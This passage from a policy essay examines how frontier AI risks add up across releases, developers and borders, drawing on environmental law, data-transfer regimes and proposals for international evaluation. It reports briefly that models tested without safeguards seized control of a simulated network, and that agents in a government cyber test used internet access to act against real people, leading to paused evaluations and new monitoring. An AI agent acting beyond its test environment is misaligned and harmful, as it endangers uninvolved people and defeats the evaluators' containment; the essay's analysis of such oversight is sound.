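For a single developer, the fixed baseline amounts to a strict cap, but it may not limit the total when there are several. If five developers each counted only their own additions, each could add 0.9 points, and the total would reach 6.5% without anyone breaking the rule. A 5% cap would prevent this, though someone would have to decide which developer could add the last of the permitted risk. A cap also takes account of better defences. If hospitals and power companies improved their security enough to cut the total by 1 point, two more models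 could pass.

A limit in relative terms would be worse than any of these. If each release could raise the current risk by a fifth, the increases would themselves grow, and ten releases would bring the yearly risk to

2% × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 12.4%.

This is the exponential growth that Raman and colleagues fear.

A cap would need an estimate of total risk, which developers can avoid making if they assess only marginal risk. Other industries do limit total risk, but usually for one installation at a time. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear power, where it is unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. Building a second plant doesn't lower the limit for the first.

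The sum of 7% also assumes that all ten models stay in use. A provider that hosts its models can retire an old one when it launches a new one, which removes most of the old model's contribution to the risk. Published weights and customers' copies remain, so a developer that has handed over its weights is less able to bring the total back down.

The same arithmetic applies if the developer sends one model to ten customers in ten countries. Each government might examine only the copy in its own country and find that it added 0.5 points, even though a criminal with access to any of the copies could attack all ten countries. The chance of theft also builds up across sites. Koessler and colleagues think a risk limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because developers serve customers globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected system.

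### Several developers, interacting risks and slow social change

Risks add up most simply through successive releases. They can also add up because several developers act at once, because one risk makes another worse, or because widespread use of AI gradually changes society.

Dividing the total risk by the number of developers can be badly misleading. In the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, one participant reasons that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. Another replies by imagining three developers whose chances of disaster are independent and 80% each. The chance of at least one disaster is then

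1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 96%. Each of the three could truthfully say that its marginal risk was only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Each developer therefore looks safer when its competitors are more dangerous. This effect almost disappears when the risks are small. If each developer had a 1% chance, its marginal risk would be about a third of the total.

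When risks interact, their combined effect can be greater than their sum. For example, a criminal might have a 10% chance of completing each of the two steps in an attack, and so a 1% chance of completing the whole attack. One company then releases a model that raises the chance for the first step to 50%, and another company releases a model that does the same for the second. Either model alone would raise the success rate by 4 points, to 5%, but both together would raise it by 24 points, to 25%. If the companies were in different countries, neither country's evaluators might test the combination. Raman and colleagues recommend evaluating how models interact because tests of individual models can greatly understate the danger. Risks can also overlap. If both models helped with the same step, the second might add almost nothing.

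Slow social change is harder to trace to a particular release. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so an evaluator who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many conversations the assistant learns which explanations the user likes and makes alternatives harder to consider.

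Li and colleagues offer this as a possibility to investigate, not as evidence of harm. They note that isolated users may have turned to the assistant because they were already isolated, and that some studies have found AI companions to reduce loneliness temporarily. Researchers would have to follow people over long periods to tell these cases apart.

Cumulative harm depends mainly on how many people use AI and how they use it, so the location of a model's weights matters little. But only a provider that hosts a model can study patterns across millions of conversations.

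### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of existential risk, meaning risks that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most writers on the subject describe what the paper calls decisive risk, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions. Manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic upheaval could each weaken institutions and public trust, until society permanently collapses after a shock it could otherwise have survived.

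Whether a catastrophe is decisive or accumulative depends on how it happens, not on how an assessor adds up probabilities. In the ten-release example, the 7% could be the chance of a single engineered epidemic, which would be decisive even though its probability adds up across releases. An accumulative catastrophe might happen without any model coming close to a dangerous capability threshold.

The two kinds of risk therefore need different evidence. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon is a reasonable way to look for decisive risk. Assessing accumulative risk would require monitoring the condition of society as well as the models, and knowing roughly how much strain institutions can take. Kasirzadeh suggests that historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring could help set these critical thresholds, but she leaves that task to others.

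### Deciding whether the total is acceptable

One way to address risks that add up is to require a developer to assess its model's risks together as well as one by one. Established methods for doing this include weighting the risks and adding them up, modelling how they affect each other, and accepting an increase in one risk in return for an equal or greater reduction in another.

American regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic releases and blast waves. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the overall level of permitted risk about the same and simplified licensing. Combining the risks was simple in this case because all three came from one launch and the regulators could measure them on the same scale.

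Risks from frontier AI are hard to add up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers' frameworks mostly accept or reject risks individually, and often include nothing explicit about the total. A model's risks can include deaths from biological weapons, financial losses from cyberattacks, loss of trust and violations of rights, which have no obvious common unit. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. It probably should for the gravest risks, because otherwise a developer could offset a greater danger of biological attack by making its model less biased.

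Ziosi and colleagues also find no shared baseline across developers and no accepted measure of risk that would reveal a gradual rise across the industry. Poorly defined risk tolerances also make developers' acceptance criteria hard to compare. Stelling and colleagues scored every developer below 25% on whether it defined its tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify, and an assessor can't add up several companies' risks if none has given a usable figure.

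The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to decide whether each risk they have identified and the overall systemic risk from the model are acceptable, and to explain how they reach both decisions. They choose their own method of combining the risks. They must also leave a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, weaknesses in the tests and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues say developers often omit such a margin from their own thresholds.

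That is more than most frameworks offer, but the judgement covers one model from one provider. In the ten-release example, a signatory could conclude each time that the overall risk from its latest model was acceptable. It would reach a different conclusion under the Code only if it counted the risk that its earlier models and other companies' models had already added.

### Risk budgets

A risk budget sets a limit in advance and divides it among the things that contribute to the risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose one for AI systems. They define risk as expected harm, which means multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They then divide it roughly into three parts:

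R ≈ R(datasets) + R(hardware) + R(models)

Each part has its own limit. A monitoring program predicts how the running system will behave and compares the prediction with what happens. If they differ, the program estimates which of the three parts is the likely cause and can change the data, hardware or models the system uses.

The three parts closely match training data, compute and weights. If a budget like this were used to track transfers, a developer that sent its weights to a new customer would record an increase in the model's share, and might have to reduce the risk elsewhere. But Banerjee and Raju designed their method for a single system in operation, whose behaviour the program can observe, so it couldn't monitor a copy on someone else's server. They also describe the division into three as an approximation that doesn't assume the parts are independent, and their mathematical guarantees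 hold only under the assumptions they list.

Applying the idea to a whole industry would raise problems that mathematics can't solve. In the example, if the starting risk is 2%, the cap is 5% and six developers split the remaining 3 percentage points equally, each gets half a point. A seventh company would have no allowance unless the others gave some up. A developer in a country that rejected the scheme could use up everyone's share. Every company would also have a reason to understate its risk, which Koessler and colleagues count among the main arguments against strict risk thresholds.

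Another drawback of a budget based on expected harm is that it treats 1,000 certain deaths as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths. Many people would consider the second much worse. Dutch nuclear regulation reflects this view by requiring an accident that would kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. An AI budget could include a similar rule, but someone would first have to decide how much less likely larger accidents must be.

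### Pooling reports of incidents

Estimates made before release can be wrong, so it also makes sense to count the harm that occurs. Current incident rules are poorly suited to this. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 and found no working method in either for combining small incidents. SB 53 applies its threshold for catastrophic harm to each incident separately, so a thousand incidents with one victim each would never reach it.

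Gomez and colleagues designed an alternative set of eight criteria and tried it on ten cases. One criterion groups incidents that have the same root cause and assesses them together. Grouping raised the severity rating for xAI's chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but together they rated 4 or 5. Under the criteria, five of the ten cases warranted international escalation, two a lower-level alert and three no action. The same team designed the criteria and ran the test, so the results show that grouping can work but not how often it would go wrong.

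EU regulation already requires banks and other financial companies to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause when they decide whether to report them. An equivalent rule for AI could group break-ins by different copies of one model, even if the copies were in different countries and belonged to different companies. Investigators would first have to identify the model, which is difficult when the attacker runs it privately.

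Some harms don't occur as distinct incidents. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused them. Regulators could miss a serious problem if they required no reports of such signs, but requiring one every time they appeared would produce a constant stream. Gomez and colleagues suggest an approach used by banks, which expect some fraud and issue an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an unusual change in how common or severe the harm was would trigger the alert.

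Pooled reports are much less useful for rare catastrophes. If the yearly risk were 2%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 82%. If the risk were 7%, that chance would still be about 48%. Regulators would therefore learn little about which figure was right from ten years without a catastrophe. Reports of near misses would help more, if companies had to submit them.

### How environmental law adds up harm

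Environmental regulators have faced the same problem for decades. One farmer clearing a field does little damage to a forest, but a thousand can destroy it. Most countries require an environmental impact assessment before a large project such as a mine or motorway. In *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, Nelson and Shirley (2022) examined the national laws of 195 countries and found that 113 included the idea of cumulative effects. Under a typical definition, the assessor has to consider the project together with other past, present and reasonably foreseeable activities, including any effects that make each other worse.

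In an ordinary environmental assessment of a new mine, the assessor may treat neighbouring mines as part of the existing conditions and estimate what the new one would add. In a cumulative assessment, the assessor treats the neighbouring mines as causes of the damage and judges the new one as part of the total. Courts have held that even a small addition can be significant where the environment is already in a bad state.

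The assessor also has to set wider boundaries in space and time. They should follow the effects beyond the site, and across borders if necessary. The Federated States of Micronesia, for example, challenged the rebuilding of a coal power plant in the Czech Republic because its emissions would contribute to climate change. There is also a treaty on environmental assessment across borders. The assessor looks ahead to projects that others are likely to build, and back to a chosen starting point. The choice of starting point can decide the result, because a forest that looks healthy compared with last year may be badly degraded compared with a century ago.

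Nelson and Shirley think these provisions could achieve a great deal but are poorly implemented. Their account of environmental assessment suggests several reasons. Deciding which effects are significant is subjective, and gathering complete information is expensive. Authorities often do little to check whether the predictions were right. The duty is also generally procedural, so officials must consider the harm but may still approve the project.

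Another difficulty is that the assessment leads to a decision about one project, while the damage comes from many. In Australia, an assessment of a large coal mine in the habitat of an endangered finch drew attention to how badly other laws had failed to limit vegetation clearing. Rejecting the mine would not have stopped the other clearing. Nelson and Shirley still see some value in such an assessment, because exposing the other causes can build political pressure to regulate them.

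### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The most useful lesson from environmental assessment is to add the risk from competitors' models to the total that a new model is judged against. A developer that uses those models as its baseline instead treats their risk as background, which makes its own model look safer. The lesson also applies to models that competitors are likely to release soon. Koessler and colleagues fear that counting these could excuse recklessness, but it would do so only if the assessor counted them in the baseline and not in the total.

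Setting boundaries by where the harm could occur also makes sense for AI, perhaps more than for most mines. Developers should state which starting date they chose and why, because comparing a model with the technology of 2023 may give a very different result from comparing it with last month's.

Other features of environmental assessment don't apply as well to AI. A regulator can measure the phosphorus in a lake and find out roughly how much the fish can tolerate, but no instrument measures the world's exposure to AI-assisted attacks. The lake's catchment area also gives the assessment a natural boundary, whereas model weights can be copied anywhere. Mines take years to plan, usually in public, while leading developers release new models every few months and keep their plans secret.

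AI can also reduce the risks it creates. Companies can use a model that finds software flaws to fix their own systems, and Tse and colleagues argue that open weights give defenders tools they can adapt and run themselves. An assessor who adds up only the dangers of each release could therefore overestimate the total risk. But a developer that claims a defensive benefit should have to provide evidence that defenders are getting it.

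Developers could start by reporting, for each release, both how much risk it adds to their last model's and how much they have added since a fixed date. In the ten-release example, the tenth report would give an increase of 0.5 points since the last model and 5 points since the fixed date. Neither figure would include competitors' models, so someone with access to every developer's reports would still have to add them up.

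## Who could carry out an assessment that spans several countries?

No single authority can inspect every copy of a model held in several countries, which makes the total risk harder to add up. Suppose a Californian developer gives a model's weights to a company in Munich, which runs them in a rented data centre in Malaysia. A criminal gets access to that copy and uses it to attack hospitals in Brazil. The American government can question the developer, European officials can question the Munich company, and Malaysian inspectors can enter the data centre. The Brazilian government may have no authority over any of these companies.

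Responsibility is just as divided after harm has happened. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives inaccurate health information, the company's liability in its own country is relatively clear, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is liable too.

### An evaluation can itself be a transfer

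A foreign evaluator who assesses cross-border movement also adds to it. Testers in London may receive a Californian model's weights, special access to the model, or results useful to a criminal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model.

| Access | What testers can do | What could leak |
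|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | Dangerous answers and ways around the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Clues to the model's size and design |
| White-box | See all the internal values and train the model further | Potentially the weights themselves |

Deeper access helps testers find dangerous abilities that black-box tests miss. A developer that gives foreign testers only the shallowest access therefore protects its model better but gets a less reliable assessment.

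Testers may also get a more dangerous version of the model than the public does. AISI tested two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network that had strong defences but no human defenders. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both models gained control of the network's research systems in every completed run. The median run of the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $168. Anyone who stole a tester's login could have used the same model without safeguards.

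Export compliance depends partly on what the testers receive. Sending weights or unpublished design documents to London is an export in the ordinary sense, so the developer needs a licence if those items are under export control. A written result may need a licence even if the model doesn't, because American and European controls already cover some technical information about producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. The rules for access through an interface are unsettled, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed.

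If the London testers then share what they received with colleagues in Singapore, that could be another export. The developer would have to know each tester's nationality, where they work and what they may pass on. There may be little time to find this out. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A standing permission for evaluators would help, and its wording has a precedent. When the Commerce Department eased the June order, it exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Reddie. A permission for evaluators could name the testing institute and cover its foreign staff in the same way, and could also state which partner institutes may see which results.

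China's draft export rules don't restrict online use, so a foreign institute could presumably run black-box tests without a licence, but it might need one to receive the model files required for deeper testing.

### Britain's lost and regained access

Testers can also lose access without a formal licensing decision. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, and for the first time left AISI out of pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a report that similar American organisations got access. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that a senior American official said this had been the policy for every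 new frontier model.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test models before their release. He was confident about the arrangement, but said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). AISI can't legally compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It is the best-funded government institute that regularly does this testing, so a country with a smaller institute could hardly expect firmer access.

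### Letting testers in while keeping the weights at home

Structured access reduces what a developer has to hand over. Testers use an interface that lets them examine some of the model's internal values, or even train it further, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can also give testers accounts that expire automatically, log everything they do, and provide a supervised room for reading sensitive documents. Testing inside protected hardware could allow even deeper access, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient first. One kind of tool also requires all the parties to be online at the same time.

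Structured access makes theft much harder, but some information still gets out. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, and testers who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. The access itself may also need an export licence.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks from outside evaluators:

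- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- tampering with the model;
- discovery of ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after the evaluation ends.

The framework rates each risk for six kinds of access, including access to training data and computing infrastructure, and assigns each countermeasure to the developer, the evaluator or both. It came out of workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, so it does not address what one government should demand before another government's staff examine a model.

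A secure testing site also has to prevent the model from acting on anything outside it. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. It had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). A developer that sends a model to foreign testers therefore has reason to assess their site much as it would a customer's.

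### How the EU assesses transfers of personal data

Companies already assess one kind of cross-border transfer every day. Under EU law, a company that sends personal data outside the European Economic Area has to make sure that the data remains protected. After the EU's Court of Justice tightened this duty in 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, recommended six steps:

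1. List the transfers, including any onward transfers by the recipient.
2. Choose a legal basis. If the European Commission has decided that a country protects data adequately, the assessment ends here. Otherwise companies usually sign standard contract clauses.
3. Check whether the recipient country's laws or practices, especially on government access to data, would undermine the contract.
4. Add protections such as encryption, or don't make the transfer if none would be enough.
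5. Complete any formalities that those protections require.
6. Review the assessment at suitable intervals.

The third step deals with lawful government demands at the new site, the risk that AI developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out. EU regulators can also treat remote access as a transfer. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data was adequately protected when staff in China viewed it remotely. TikTok said it would appeal.

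The case also shows the weakness of relying on a company's own account. TikTok had told the inquiry that it didn't store Europeans' data in China, then disclosed in April 2025 that it had found some on servers there. The regulator opened its inquiry in 2021, so European users waited almost four years for a decision.

The Commission's judgements about whole countries save companies a lot of work, but the Court of Justice can overturn them. It struck down two arrangements for data transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American surveillance. A similar list of countries that protect AI weights adequately would be convenient, but a company in a country with strong laws could still guard its data centre badly.

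Transfers of personal data and model weights also differ in whom they can harm. Personal data describes particular people, who have legal rights over it and can complain. An attack with a stolen model could hurt people who had no connection with the transfer and had never heard of it. Encryption also helps less with weights, unless the recipient only stores them without running the model. The European Data Protection Board acknowledged the same problem for personal data that a recipient has to read.

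The EU's procedure could sometimes apply to weights directly. The Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. If someone could extract people's details from a model, sending its weights abroad might count as a transfer of personal data. The assessment would cover privacy, but not whether the model could help someone attack a hospital.

### China's security assessment of outgoing data

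In China, a company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, to send important data abroad. It also needs approval to send large quantities of personal data, such as non-sensitive data on more than a million people in a year.

The company first assesses the transfer itself, including the recipient's security and the laws of its country. It then applies through the provincial regulator, which checks that the application is complete. The national regulator decides whether to accept the application and consults other agencies. It normally has 45 working days to decide, but can take longer in complicated cases. An approval lasts three years. The company must apply again sooner if certain things change, including the purpose of the transfer, the recipient's legal environment or who actually controls the recipient.

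China therefore already has a rule that requires reassessment after some of the events that matter most for weights. If AI law used the same rule, the sale of the Munich company would require a reassessment even if the weights stayed on the same server.

The regulator does refuse some transfers. It reported that by March 2025 it had assessed 44 applications involving important data and rejected seven. The applications covered 509 separate items of data, and it approved 325 of them. These figures show that officials examine what a company wants to send, but not whether the refusals prevented any harm. The system was also burdensome enough that in March 2024 the government exempted many routine transfers, such as those for hotel bookings and cross-border shopping.

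This procedure mainly protects China's security and the interests of people in China. Someone in Brazil who might be harmed by a transfer has no role in it.

### The Espoo Convention

Environmental law does give other countries a role in assessing projects. Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, a government considering a project such as a nuclear power station must consult any member country the project could seriously harm. The procedure has three main stages.

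The country planning the project tells its neighbour at least as early as it tells its own public. The neighbour says whether it wants to take part. If the two governments disagree about whether serious harm is likely, the neighbour can ask for a commission of experts to examine the question.

During consultation, the neighbouring country receives an assessment of the likely effects, the alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. People in the affected area can comment on the assessment, and the two governments discuss it.

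The country planning the project makes the final decision, but it must take due account of the assessment and the comments, and send its neighbour the decision and the reasons for it. If important new information emerges before work begins, the governments may have to consult again. They can also agree to monitor the project afterwards.

The procedure can work for large projects involving many governments. All nine countries around the Baltic Sea took part in consultations on the first Nord Stream gas pipeline, including Russia, which had signed the convention but not ratified it. A country can therefore cooperate on one project without ratifying the convention. This would matter for AI because the United States hasn't ratified it either, and China isn't a party to it.

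But the convention gives neighbours no veto. Lithuania objected for years to a Belarusian nuclear power station about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. In 2019 the convention's members found that Belarus had broken the rules, partly because it had not properly explained its choice of site. The plant started producing electricity in 2020.

| Procedure | Who assesses the risk | Who can stop the transfer or project | Do affected foreigners have a say? |
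|---|---|---|---|
| EU personal-data transfers | The company | The company or a regulator | Not usually |
| China's data security assessment | The company, then the government | The government | No |
| Espoo Convention | Usually the project's developer, under its government's supervision | The government planning the project | Yes, but no veto |

The Espoo procedure wouldn't suit AI well, mainly because of geography. Belarus could work out which countries were downwind of its plant, but a stolen copy of a model could hurt people anywhere with an internet connection. Notifying every government about every transfer would be unworkable and would show thieves where to look. Consultations can also take years, which is too slow for AI releases.

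A narrower version might work. The developer's government could notify the government of the country that will host the weights, and the customer's government if that is a different one. Either could point out, for example, that the proposed site had recently been broken into. Brazil would not be consulted but could be warned if the copy went missing.

### Recognising another country's assessment

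Governments could save work by accepting each other's assessments. American and European drug regulators do this for many factory inspections, so the same factory doesn't need a visit from both. The arrangement took a long time to set up. The two sides signed an agreement in 1998 but never fully carried out its original provisions on drug factories. A new version took effect in 2017, but American regulators didn't finish evaluating the inspectorates of all the EU's members until July 2019.

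Mutual recognition suits some parts of an AI assessment better than others. A capability score doesn't depend on the country, so a German regulator could accept AISI's score and avoid giving another group of testers access to a model without safeguards. Someone would still have to assess the Malaysian building and the customer's staff locally.

Each government would also have to trust the other's independence. A government that wants its companies to win foreign contracts may be reluctant to report that their best model is dangerous. The drug regulators' agreement lets each side carry out its own inspection when it sees a need, and an AI agreement would need a similar exception.

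### Joint testing by government institutes

Countries can recognise each other's assessments more easily if their evaluators test models in similar ways, and a group of government institutes has been working on this since November 2024. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

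The network has carried out three joint testing exercises. In the latest, published in July 2025, members tested AI agents for risks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. AISI names participants from all ten members except the United States. The members were trying to improve testing methods and did not jointly decide whether any model was safe.

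In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to best practice. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators who compare models score all answers the same way. It allows them to vary the prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is. This guidance is useful groundwork for mutual recognition, because a German regulator can learn little from a British score without knowing how the testers obtained it.

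The guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and models' tendencies, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it perfectly, get the same score and disagree about whether the model was too dangerous to send abroad. It doesn't address the location of weights. The network plans to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

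Members also have to decide what to tell each other and the public. In an article for the network, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding hazardous biological or cyber datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. National interests also affect cooperation. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says that CAISI will use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests as well as good measurement. The network could still be a good place to compare results, but it couldn't force the Munich company to share its records or the Malaysian data centre to let assessors in.

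### An international agency tied to chip supply

A stronger body would need a way to make countries cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to advanced chips to do this. Each country would first regulate frontier training at home, with risk assessments before training, security requirements, data centre audits and independent tests before release. An International AI Agency, which Belfield compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether these national systems met common standards.

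A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join, because members would not export the most advanced chips to any country whose system the agency had not certified. Belfield expects the arrangement to grow in stages. The agency would start with evaluations and build on the network of government institutes, then monitor compliance and eventually try out data centre inspections. The chip agreement would start with a unique identity for each chip and a register of owners, followed by random audits.

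In the example, Malaysia would need a certified system before it could import the chips for its data centre. The agency would check the quality of Malaysia's supervision and might help inspect the building, but Malaysian officials would do most of the work. This is more realistic than having a small international staff examine every site in the world.

Belfield argues for using chips because very few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under an existing export agreement has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will keep requiring enormous, highly visible training runs, and accepts that the proposal would be much less attractive if developers could spread training across many sites or achieve the same results with far less computing.

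Even if that assumption holds for training, withholding the next shipment of chips wouldn't stop the attack on Brazil, because the criminal already has a working copy. The threat would also have little effect on a country that could make its own advanced chips or had already stockpiled enough. The agency would be best at making large data centres accountable, which would help prevent thefts but wouldn't let it track every copy.

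Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could jointly train frontier models at a few highly secure facilities. This would leave fewer sites and companies to assess. But governments would have to share control of an extremely valuable technology, and countries outside the partnership might trust its safety claims even less than a company's.

### Which tasks need international cooperation?

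Not every part of an assessment needs a treaty or a new agency. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, use four factors to decide which AI issues governments should handle together. The Munich company's copy illustrates how each could apply:

- **Cross-border externalities:** people in Brazil could suffer from a decision made in California, Munich or Malaysia.
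- **Regulatory arbitrage:** a company could choose a data centre in whichever country has the weakest rules.
- **Uneven governance capacity:** few governments have enough experts to test a frontier model.
- **Interoperability:** a developer may have to repeat similar work if each country requires a different test.

Dennis and colleagues find that international cooperation has strong benefits in five of the nine policy areas they consider: model evaluations, oversight of compute providers (companies that supply computing power to others), incident monitoring, risk management protocols and tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction.

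These results support cooperation on two of the tasks in the example, testing the model and supervising the Malaysian data centre. They offer less support for an international system to trace training data. The weaker result for chip distribution doesn't necessarily count against Belfield's plan, which uses chips mainly as an incentive to accept evaluation and oversight.

Even if countries have strong reasons to cooperate, they may not need one central body. *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?* draws on the history of other international regimes and finds that a central organisation can be more efficient and have more political power, but can also be slow and brittle. It also finds that strict rules make it harder to persuade countries to join. For frontier AI, an agency without the United States or China would miss the developers that matter most, but one that needed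 both countries' agreement might accept very weak rules.

### What governments and companies would give up

Governments would lose some control under any of these options. A country that accepts a foreign assessment gives up the chance to reach its own conclusion, and one that admits inspectors lets foreigners into buildings that its army or intelligence agencies may also use. The United States would lose the most by sharing decisions about the leading American models, since it can already restrict them by itself. Governments that depend on those models have more reason to want an international arrangement but less power to get one. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and hopes for a global agreement, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

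Companies worry more about secrecy. In 2024 sixteen of them promised to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, safety information too sensitive to publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that before a large training run companies could share the location, ownership and total computing power of the data centres, a description of the training data and the security measures. Companies already have this information, so collecting it should cost little. Publishing it could help competitors estimate a developer's costs or help attackers choose a target, so Belfield would give the riskiest details only to trusted bodies.

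But some foreign governments need to know too. If the Californian developer told only the US government about the copy in Malaysia, Malaysian officials might not realise that the building needed special protection. Yet any of the four governments could leak the complete file if they all received it, and some might use it to help their own companies.

Each government could instead receive only what it needs for its part of the assessment. American officials could test the model and share their conclusions about its capabilities. European officials could examine the Munich company and Malaysian officials could inspect the data centre, and neither would have to see the weights. One of the three governments would have to combine the findings, and the developer's government is the obvious choice because it can most easily stop the weights from leaving. The other two would need a right to object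 before the transfer, since no government could be sure of getting the weights back afterwards.

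## Should movement be part of the safety evaluation, a separate review or a reason to evaluate again?

Suppose a Californian developer has evaluated a model, judged the risk acceptable and put the model on sale. Three months later, the developer wants to copy the weights to a partner company's data centre in Nairobi so that customers in East Africa get faster answers. Several governments could share the work of checking the transfer, but someone first has to decide whether the transfer needs checking and whether that check has anything to do with the original evaluation.

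The developer could widen its risk assessment to include the new site and the partner. It could leave the assessment alone and have the copy reviewed separately under export control and security law. Or it could keep its capability tests as they are and evaluate the model again when certain transfers occur. Hardly anyone has argued outright for one of these options, but several authors hold views that support part of one.

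### The case for a wider assessment

When a developer calls a model's risk acceptable, that judgment usually depends on more than the model itself. The developer may assume that its filters block most dangerous requests, that its staff can close an abuser's account and that no outsider can retrain the weights. If a partner's technicians in Nairobi can reach the weights, the last assumption may be false. The test results would still be correct, but they would no longer show that the risk is acceptable. An assessment is therefore incomplete unless it records who holds the weights and where.

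Buhl and colleagues come close to this view by including access to the model in a safety case's scope, as do Tse and colleagues by counting a model's surroundings as part of its risk. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give a more general reason to look beyond the model. The many uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except technical features such as its size and training compute, so rules for the model as a whole tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". But Wang and colleagues would rather regulate particular uses, and everything that contributes to the risk of each use, than add more questions to one evaluation of the model.

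Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should have to reduce a model's foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary review currently leaves out open models. If so, the review misses the kind of release that removes most of a developer's control. However, neither article discusses a private copy in a partner's data centre or argues that an assessment should cover border crossings as such.

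### The case for a separate review

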